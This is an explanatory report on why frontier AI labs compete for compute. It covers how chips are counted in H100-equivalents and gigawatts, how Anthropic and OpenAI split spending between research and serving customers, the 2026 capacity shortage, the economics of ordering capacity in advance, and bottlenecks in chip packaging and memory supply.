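# Why frontier AI labs race for compute: chip volume, fabs and deployed capacity

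## What counts as AI compute, and how is it measured?

AI compute is the computing power used to build and run AI. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic inside AI models. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable models. Much of the public discussion of compute relies on estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Its overview, *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), reports that leaders at most of the major AI companies say publicly that they want more chips than they can get.

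Labs use compute for training and inference. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until it does its tasks well, which often takes thousands of chips running for weeks. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers for paying customers or the lab's own staff. Labs also run many experiments before committing to a large training run, and analysts usually count these with training as research and development (R&D) compute.

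Several labs say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. There is no agreed test for it. An "AGI race" is the competition, between companies or countries, to get there first or not far behind whoever does. In Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI's Sarah Friar on the investment needed to advance AI*, for example, OpenAI's chief financial officer discusses both the path to AGI and the investment that would give the United States an edge. Compute matters in this race because the labs treat it as the input they are shortest of. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) called it "the scarcest resource in AI", though OpenAI uses that claim to raise money.

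### From design files to a running chip

A chip begins as a set of files describing its physical layout. A company like Nvidia or AMD takes a year or longer to produce them, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The designer sends the files to a fab (a chip factory), almost always one belonging to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which builds the circuits on silicon wafers about 30 centimetres across. Each wafer yields many logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. TSMC then uses a packaging process called CoWoS to join the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which completes the AI chip. Server makers typically put eight of Nvidia's H100 chips in a server, or 72 of its newer Blackwell chips in a rack. A lab can use the chips once the servers are running in a data centre with networking, cooling and a power supply.

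News reports often blur four roles: who designs a chip, who makes it, who owns it and who uses it. For example, Anthropic might run a model on a TPU, Google's own AI chip. Google designed the chip's architecture. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, another chip company, did the physical design and placed the order. TSMC manufactured the chip, and Google owns it and rents it to Anthropic. A figure for "Google's compute" might include that chip, but a figure for Google DeepMind's compute should not.

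OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google probably owns more AI compute than anyone, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts DeepMind's share of it at around half in 2025, with a plausible range of a third to two thirds. The rest went to cloud customers and Google's other products.

Companies also change roles. SpaceX, which now owns the lab once called xAI, agreed in May 2026 to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a competitor of that lab. OpenAI, long only a user of chips, has begun designing them too. Friar (2026) announced the first measured results from OpenAI's Jalapeño chip in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*.

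Even which compute a lab "uses" can be unclear. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI may not be able to redirect to research. Epoch AI leaves that capacity out of OpenAI's total but counts the equivalent capacity for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for the chips and books all the revenue. Epoch estimates that such choices could change its totals for the two labs by 10 to 25%.

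### Counting chips, and counting H100-equivalents

The number of chips is the simplest measure but the least informative, since one chip may do several times the work of another. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, but the computing power in those shipments doubled because Google was moving to a more powerful TPU. Counts also depend on what is considered one chip. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, referred to 6 million Blackwell GPUs (Nvidia's word for its AI chips), counting each of the two dies in 3 million packages as a GPU.

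Analysts therefore convert everything to H100-equivalents, or H100e. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most widely in 2023 and 2024. The conversion, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it, is a ratio of peak speeds:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 peaks at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 H100e. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3, and Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, as 2.53. "8-bit" means that the chip uses eight binary digits for each number. Less precise numbers allow faster arithmetic, and Epoch chose 8 bits because it understands that the major labs now use that format widely for both training and inference.

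The peak speed on a chip's specification sheet doesn't reflect how quickly the chip can fetch the data it needs from memory, and in inference the chip often waits for that data. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but both count as exactly 1 H100e. Epoch AI considers the conversion to H100e most accurate for training, where calculation speed is usually the bottleneck.

For inference the error can be large. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. It estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once when the model is working as an agent, with 262,000 tokens (fragments of words) of earlier material already in memory. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, reports that the world's inference capacity grew 4.6 times on this index between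 mid-2025 and mid-2026, while capacity in peak 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. A GB300, the later Blackwell chip, has eight times the modelled inference capacity of an H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. In H100e it counts for only about two and a half times as much. The index gives only estimates, however, and when Epoch checked it against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput.

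Software also affects how much work chips do, and no hardware unit measures this. In the November 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, better software raised training speed on unchanged hardware by about 20% for AMD and by 20 to 85% for Nvidia, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. The arrangement of the chips also matters. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia system that gets more work out of the same peak speed by using some chips for the memory-heavy part of inference and others for the calculation-heavy part.

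Finally, H100e measures capacity, some of which may be idle. When Epoch estimates the compute a lab "uses", it means the chips available to the lab, and it does not model how many hours they run.

### Converting gigawatts

Labs and data centre companies tend to measure compute in gigawatts of electrical power instead. Friar's January 2026 post gave OpenAI's capacity as 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. No other frontier lab has published such a series.

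Converting these figures requires knowing which kind of power they describe. The narrowest measure is the chips' rated draw. IT power also includes the rest of the computing equipment, such as server components and networking. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses, and Epoch AI estimates that it is roughly twice the chips' rated draw. Epoch thinks there is about a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power. If the 1.9 GW were facility power, it would correspond to only just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch finds surprisingly low.

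Once IT power is assumed, the next step is to calculate how much of it each type of chip needs. An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip, which Epoch multiplies by 1.14 to account for other IT equipment, giving 1,453 watts. The same calculation gives 2,090 watts for a GB200, but that chip is equivalent to 2.53 H100s, going by its specifications.

| Chip | IT power per chip (watts) | H100e per chip | Watts per H100e |
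|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 | 1.00 | 1,453 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | about 1,330 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | about 830 |

A gigawatt of H100s is thus about 690,000 H100e, and a gigawatt of GB200s about 1.2 million. OpenAI's figure depends on its mix of chips, which it has not published. Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling about three months earlier, to allow time for installation. That implies roughly three chips of the H100's generation for every two Blackwells by the end of 2025, which works out to about 945 H100e per megawatt. The full model also includes some older, less efficient chips and allows for error in each input. Its estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Dividing 1.9 GW by 1.74 million gives roughly 1.1 kilowatts per H100e.

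The same calculation for earlier years shows that this figure has been falling. The H100e estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| End of year | OpenAI's reported power (GW) | Estimated H100e | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | about 1,940 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | about 1,550 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | about 1,090 |

Power grew 9.5 times in two years and compute about 17 times, so tracking only gigawatts misses almost half of the growth. Epoch derived the H100e figures in the last column from the gigawatts and its assumption about the chips, so they are not an independent measurement, and the starting figure of 0.2 GW is heavily rounded. Still, it is hard to doubt that compute grew faster than power, because leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year. Whole installations improve somewhat more slowly. *Trends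 in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months and their power needs every 13, which works out to about a third more performance per watt each year.

Gigawatts are an even less reliable measure of compute for inference. Forkast reports a benchmark in which a rack of GB300s served roughly 20 times as many AI agents per megawatt as the H200 at a set speed. Comparing the two by H100e per megawatt would show a gap of less than 2 to 1.

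Another problem is that many of the gigawatts in announcements do not exist yet. In January 2025, OpenAI committed to securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). That figure is committed capacity, while the 1.9 GW was online capacity, meaning chips that were installed, powered and running.

### How outsiders estimate compute, and how wrong they can be

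Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so outsiders estimate them from revenue. Nvidia reported $111 billion of revenue from AI computing hardware and related products between February and October 2025. Epoch AI splits such totals between chip types using remarks from Nvidia's earnings calls, then divides by an estimated price for each type, such as $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, disclosed actual totals through October 2025 of 4 million chips from the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell estimate was about 15% too low, which is a respectable error, but outsiders know more about Nvidia than about any other chip company.

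Google's chips are harder to estimate because Google does not sell most of its TPUs. Epoch AI therefore starts from Broadcom's revenue and estimates what each TPU costs to produce and what margin Broadcom adds. In January 2026, Epoch revised its estimate of how quickly Google had moved to newer TPU generations. The estimated number of TPUs rose by about 5% and their computing power by 36%, according to Epoch's record of changes.

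Epoch's worst error was in its estimate for Amazon's chips. It had inferred Trainium2 volumes from deployments at Project Rainier, the group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. After Amazon disclosed a number, Epoch cut its estimate in March 2026 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. At 0.66 H100e per chip, the cut removed about 700,000 H100e, equal to about two fifths of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch had already said that Trainium was its weakest estimate. The top of its 90% range for chip sales is typically twice the bottom.

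Estimates of how much compute each lab uses include all of these errors and add others. The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported, because Epoch could check it with a second calculation from reported cloud spending and rental prices. That calculation gave 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power, but the two methods disagreed by about a third for the end of 2024. The 1.4 GW figure for Anthropic's power at the end of 2025 comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which is not a neutral source. It implies that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. The two figures could both be true if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, but nobody outside the companies can tell which explanation is right.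 Given these uncertainties, a gap of 10 or 20% between two labs' estimates means very little, though a threefold gap is probably real.

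## Why do frontier labs want more compute than they have?

Frontier labs use compute to train models, run experiments and serve customers, and increasingly to run their own models as programmers and research assistants. All of this work draws on the same limited stock of chips. Anthropic schedules training around its customers' busiest hours, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

### Final training runs and scaling laws

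A final training run produces the model that a lab releases. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model reads trillions of tokens of text and learns to predict each next token. Researchers call its average prediction error the loss. Around 2020 they found that loss falls smoothly as models get bigger and read more, and they named these regularities scaling laws. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

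L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. The 1.69 is error that remains at any scale, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from using too small a model, and the third is the error from training on too little text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

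DeepMind's test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training it took about 6 × 10^23 operations, which 1,000 H100s could do in 17 days if each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. With ten times the compute, a lab could make both the model and its training data about 3.2 times larger, and the loss would fall to about 1.86. The avoidable part of the loss, which is the sum of the last two terms, would shrink by 29%, and another tenfold increase would remove a similar share of what was left. Steady progress by this route therefore requires multiplying compute repeatedly.

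The formula is now mostly of historical interest. It minimizes the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, but leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A lab with hundreds of millions of users usually prefers a smaller model trained on more text, because each answer takes less compute. Loss is also only a rough guide to how well a model writes software or does research.

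Labs have made training runs bigger partly by making them longer. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Training a model for more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. On current trends, labs will reach that limit around 2027. To keep scaling at the same rate after that, they will need to use more chips at once.

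### Experiments and reinforcement learning

Final training runs account for less than half of R&D compute at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the only companies for which Epoch AI could make the comparison. The rest goes to experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data. Experiments take a lot of compute because many ideas fail, and an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Researchers therefore have to test an idea at several model sizes before they use it in a final run. A lab with more chips can test more ideas at once, and at sizes closer to that of the final model.

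Reinforcement learning has added another large use of compute since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The model generates most of the text it trains on, so the lab has to run inference during training. Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes 64 attempts at each of 100,000 problems and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt. It generates 128 billion tokens. The compute needed rises with both the number of attempts and their length, so training a model to do tasks that take hours requires a lot of it. The lab also needs ordinary computers to run the software that the model practises on.

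### Serving customers and running research agents

Reasoning models also use more compute per answer, because they may write thousands of tokens of working before they reply. An agent, which carries out a task by itself over many steps, can write millions. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, explained in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to 100 times the compute. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reported in April 2026 that token use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had grown 15-fold in a year.

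A lab can also use large amounts of inference compute on a single hard problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for one agent. A lab with a hundredth of the chips available would have needed about a year to do the same amount of work. Compute may not fully explain the result, though. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with an Anthropic researcher. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

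Labs also use agents for their own research. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Labs record such work as R&D even though the chips are running inference, so the share of compute used to serve customers understates the share used for inference.

### How the money divides

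Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. On 26 October 2026 it made public its S-1, the prospectus a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, and a week later it added third-quarter results. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year and that at most 27% of it went to serving customers. That ceiling, about $2.4 billion, matches the company's cost of revenue as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). At least $6.5 billion therefore went to R&D.

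Only estimates from press reports are available for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. By 2025 the split was roughly even, although another Epoch AI analysis puts inference at 40%. The table also includes Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic, compiled from press reports, and for the two Chinese companies, compiled from their prospectuses.

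| Company | Period | R&D compute | Serving customers | Share for serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $4.0bn | $1.8bn | 31% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | – | – | 40–50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 40% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | at least $6.5bn | at most $2.4bn | at most 27% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142m | $38m | 21% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183m | $9m | 5% |

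The two leading labs seem to have moved in opposite directions, perhaps partly because they have different kinds of customers. OpenAI serves around a billion people, many of whom pay nothing, while about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. The 2025 figures for Anthropic are unreliable, so the size of its shift is uncertain.

Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.72 in the third quarter. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports compute spending of $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter, when revenue was $17.0 billion.

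These totals cover research as well as serving. Serving alone looks far more profitable, since each dollar Anthropic spent on it in the first half of 2026 brought in almost $7. If customers were waiting, the company could in principle have earned much more that year by moving chips from research to serving. It kept nearly three quarters of its spending on R&D, which suggests that it values its next models very highly. However, the $7 average overstates the revenue it gave up, because many of the users whose access it restricted were on flat monthly subscriptions and would have paid nothing extra.

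### The shortage of 2026

In late March 2026, some of Claude's heaviest users reported reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their limits faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Paying customers also had outages. OpenAI was under pressure too. It began closing Sora, its video generator, while its coding assistant, Codex, grew to four million developers a week.

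Usage limits alone are weak evidence of a shortage. As Heim pointed out, a subscriber who uses AI ten times as much as another costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same monthly fee, so a company would need some limit even if it had plenty of chips. A company could also raise prices until demand fell, but Heim thought the labs preferred to ration access so that everyone got some.

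The prices labs pay for compute are better evidence. GPU rental prices rose by about 30%, although ageing chips normally get cheaper to rent. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute bill. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic would probably not pay that premium if it could get enough compute under multi-year contracts in time.

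Anthropic also states in its prospectus that demand exceeds the compute it has. It has an incentive to say so, because a shortage of chips worries investors less than a shortage of customers. Some of its third-quarter results fit the claim poorly. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and lower prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A company that was turning away customers on every product would have little reason to cut prices. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for products like Claude Code, the company's coding tool, is nearing saturation. One quarter of results isn't enough to tell, but the evidence for a severe shortage is stronger for the spring than for the autumn.

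### How much compute should a lab order?

Labs can't fix a compute shortage quickly. Downing reports that Anthropic commits to capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, because suppliers need that time to make chips and prepare powered buildings for them. Suppliers are also reluctant to build ahead of orders. Heim said that TSMC, for example, could go bankrupt if it built factories and then failed to keep them busy.

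Differences in growth rate compound over such a delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has talked about demand growing fivefold or tenfold a year. The faster rate would require twice as much capacity as the slower one after 12 months, and 2.8 times as much after 18 months.

A simplified example shows why a lab might order enough compute for the high end of its demand forecast. Anthropic's cost of revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 15 cents per dollar of sales. The example assumes that all of this cost is compute, that the lab must order capacity in advance and that unused capacity is worthless. The lab would then lose 85 cents of profit on each dollar of sales it missed for lack of capacity, but only 15 cents on unused capacity that could have served a dollar of sales.

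Let p be the probability that demand turns out lower than the amount ordered. Adding a little more capacity gains the lab 85 × (1 − p) cents on average and costs it 15 × p cents. These are equal when p is 0.85, so the lab should order for the 85th percentile of demand, which is enough to cover 85% of the futures it considers possible. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to decide each morning how many papers to buy.

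For example, suppose a lab with $10 billion of revenue thinks sevenfold growth is most likely but sees about a 15% chance of tenfold growth or more. It should order enough compute for tenfold growth, which costs $15 billion a year. If growth is sevenfold, it wastes $4.5 billion. If it orders for sevenfold growth and demand grows tenfold, it misses $30 billion of sales, which would have brought in $25.5 billion of profit.

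The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Anthropic keeps only about 66 cents of each dollar after paying its partners and marketing costs, which lowers the target slightly. It can also rent short-term compute when it runs out. If that costs twice as much as compute ordered in advance, ordering too little costs the lab an extra 15 cents per dollar of sales instead of 85, as long as chips are available to rent. A lab that expects to grow also commits to more research compute. Anthropic's total compute spending was 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and it still has to pay for the compute it has committed to if sales are lower than expected.

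| Assumption | Loss per dollar of sales if capacity is too small | Loss per dollar of sales if capacity is too large | Percentile to order for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving costs only | 85 cents | 15 cents | 85th |
| Partner fees and marketing also deducted | 66 cents | 15 cents | 81st |
| Short-term compute available at twice the price | 15 cents | 15 cents | 50th |
| All compute, including research, ordered in line with expected sales | 52 cents | 48 cents | 52nd |

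If compute took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, the last figure would fall to about the 42nd percentile. The case for ordering far more than expected demand is therefore strong for serving capacity but much weaker for a lab's compute as a whole.

Amodei has warned about the risk of buying too much compute. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, he said in a podcast in early 2026 that if growth came a year late, or was fivefold instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". Axios quotes him as saying there is "no hedge on earth" against that risk.

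Suppose the same imaginary lab plans for $100 billion of revenue and commits to $48 billion of compute. If revenue grows fivefold to $50 billion, the lab keeps about $40 billion after partner fees and marketing. It is then $8 billion short before paying any salaries, which is a serious loss but one it could survive. If the growth arrives a year late and revenue stays at $10 billion, the lab is $40 billion short, which few companies could survive. The percentile rule leaves out this danger because it maximises average profit without accounting for bankruptcy.

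Anthropic could probably survive a year without growth. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and the $69.8 billion of commitments due over the following year roughly equal its annualized third-quarter revenue. Several years without growth would be harder to survive, because its commitments rise steeply after the first year.

A lab with too many chips can use them for research or rent them out, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1. Renting works well if only one lab has overestimated demand. If customers everywhere want less AI than the industry expected, every lab will have spare chips at once and rental prices will collapse. Amodei is right that a lab has no good protection against that.

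He had earlier presented Anthropic as the careful company. In December 2025 he said that some competitors were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and two months later he suggested that some of them had not done the calculations. OpenAI said that it committed capital "in tranches against real demand signals", according to Tom's Hardware. By October 2026 Anthropic's founders were telling investors that their own spending plans "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance", according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. After a spring of usage limits and outages, they were evidently more worried than before about having too little compute.

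### Why labs care how much their rivals have

A frontier lab needs more compute to grow, and it also loses out when a competitor has more. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. When Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Chips and data centres that one lab has booked are unavailable to the others. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, warned that Anthropic might have to accept lower-quality compute because OpenAI was securing the best supply.

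An early lead may also grow, because revenue pays for compute, compute helps a lab build better models, and better models bring in more revenue. When Anthropic earned only 40 cents per dollar of compute, investors covered the difference. At around $2 per dollar, its customers can pay for the compute and much of the next expansion. The cycle can still fail if extra compute stops producing much better models, or if better models stop earning much more money. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) makes the second argument, saying that several models are good enough for most business tasks, so customers choose the cheapest.

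Labs also hope that AI will speed up AI research. A lab could then use its chips to do research, and use the resulting better models to do more. Rijo reports that Anthropic now warns investors it may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If that happens, a lab a few months behind could find it much harder to catch up. The evidence so far doesn't show how large the effect is. Claude can write 90% of Anthropic's code without making research ten times faster, because people still choose what to work on and experiments still take time. If agents suggest more experiments, labs also need more chips to run those experiments.

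OpenAI made the competitive argument openly in April 2026, in a memo to its investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". It estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 and expected it to reach 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. OpenAI itself had identified more than 8 GW and planned for 30 GW by 2030. "That gap matters because compute is now a product constraint," it wrote, according to Kim. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* that OpenAI also argued new infrastructure would let it train more capable models and serve each token more cheaply. Anthropic replied that it took a "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure" and was making its largest compute commitment yet.

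Events in the following months only partly supported the memo. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter despite its smaller capacity. In the third quarter, however, its growth slowed and its expensive short-term compute pushed it back into an operating loss, while daily use of OpenAI's Codex rose tenfold from early August. OpenAI also made its forecast of Anthropic's capacity before May, when Anthropic signed the first of its deals for SpaceX's chips (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). OpenAI's lead at the end of 2026 may therefore have been smaller than it had told investors to expect.

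## How many AI chips are made, and what limits the number?

In the last three months of 2025, five chip designers shipped AI chips with the combined computing power of about 4.5 million H100s. Nvidia accounted for almost two thirds of that, according to *Ranked*, a chart from the data visualisation site Voronoi.

| Designer | Shipments, fourth quarter of 2025 (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
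| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

That quarter made up more than a fifth of all the AI compute ever sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Around 16 million of that was running, assuming chips take about three months to go from sale to operation.

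The stock has grown since then. Epoch AI's sales records add up to roughly 12 million H100e by mid-2025, and multiplying that by the next year's 2.6-fold growth gives a little over 30 million by mid-2026. Half of that was in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, although Nvidia began shipping them only in late 2024. Google's output has also risen quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about twice Google's figure in the table.

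AI chip sales are still growing exponentially, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales from 2022 to 2025 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, or doubling every seven months. In October 2026, it estimated that sales had grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. The older figure is higher largely because it includes 2023, when the H100 arrived and sales grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its next chip, Rubin, by the end of July.

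More powerful chips explain most of Nvidia's recent growth. Epoch estimates that the company sold about 1.07 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million a year later, while the computing power in those chips rose from 830,000 to 2.4 million H100 equivalents. The number of chips will probably continue to grow more slowly than their total computing power. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the world's data centres held about 20 million AI chips and that this number would double roughly every nine months, to about 200 million by the end of 2028. In Epoch's analysis, the nine-month doubling applies to computing power, not the number of chips.

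Nvidia's suppliers may have increased their output even though the number of chips stayed flat. A Blackwell chip contains two large logic dies where an H100 has one, and it carries more memory, so each one uses much more factory capacity.

### From wafer to finished chip

TSMC builds the circuits on a wafer layer by layer, using processes it calls 3 nm or 5 nm. These names identify manufacturing generations and no longer measure any part of the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a process in the 5 nm family that TSMC markets as 4 nm, while Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 use 3 nm. To print the finest patterns, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

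A wafer has room for about 65 dies of the size Nvidia uses, but not all of them work. Epoch AI estimates that the yield, the share that passes testing, is 50 to 85% for advanced processes. Larger dies fall at the lower end of that range because they are more likely to contain a flaw. Testing the wafer and cutting it up takes one to four weeks.

TSMC needs the HBM stacks before it can begin CoWoS packaging, which places the stacks and logic dies side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between the memory and logic. In the older version, CoWoS-S, 95 to 99% of packages work. Blackwell requires a newer version, CoWoS-L, which has somewhat lower yields. A failed package is expensive because the good dies and memory inside it are wasted.

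Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks. Epoch AI therefore assumes that a chip enters packaging eight weeks before its sale, with a plausible range of six to ten, and that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the sale, with a range of eight to 14. The ten weeks exclude the time TSMC spends making the wafer. An earlier Epoch analysis placed logic fabrication about 16 weeks before shipment, so a chip shipped at the end of June contains logic that TSMC was making in early March.

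Very few companies can do any of this work. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of each market by adding the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. EUV lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174. Cloud computing, which attracts far more attention from regulators, scores 1,410.

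### How much of the world's supply goes into AI chips

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's advanced logic, HBM and CoWoS capacity went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025, to find out which step was holding back production. It started from its estimates of chip sales and worked out when the factories had used the parts for those chips. It added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold, such as the 600,000 to 700,000 H20s (a weaker chip for the Chinese market) that Nvidia was left with when US export rules changed in April 2025. It then multiplied the number of chips by the parts in each one, allowing for failures, to get the total use of each part.

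The calculation also requires world supply, which manufacturers don't publish in a convenient form. For 3 nm logic in the fourth quarter of 2025, Epoch divided TSMC's 3 nm revenue of $8.01 billion by an assumed $20,000 per wafer, giving 400,000 wafers. It then assumed that TSMC had 90% of world capacity, which brought the total to about 445,000. SemiAnalysis independently estimated TSMC's shipments at 385,000, so the method seems reasonable. For packaging, Epoch drew a straight line between analysts' estimates of capacity at the end of each year. It measured HBM in dollars, starting from Micron's statements that the market was worth about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

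The study found that the four designers used over 90% of both CoWoS and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced logic. Epoch later revised these figures to 87%, 90% and 10%. The change over time is more interesting than the annual totals:

| Four designers' share of world supply | Fourth quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
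| HBM | 64% | 85% | 97% |

Packaging was the main limit on AI chip production at the start of this period, but memory was by the end. In between, TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS packaging capacity, and Nvidia moved to chips with far more memory.

A high share doesn't prove there was a shortage, because HBM goes almost entirely into AI chips and their designers would buy most of it even during a glut. Stronger evidence is that SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for the year, and that TSMC's chief executive repeatedly said CoWoS was sold out into 2026. The low share for logic is more informative, because phone and PC makers buy most of those wafers and a designer who needed more could outbid them without waiting for a new factory.

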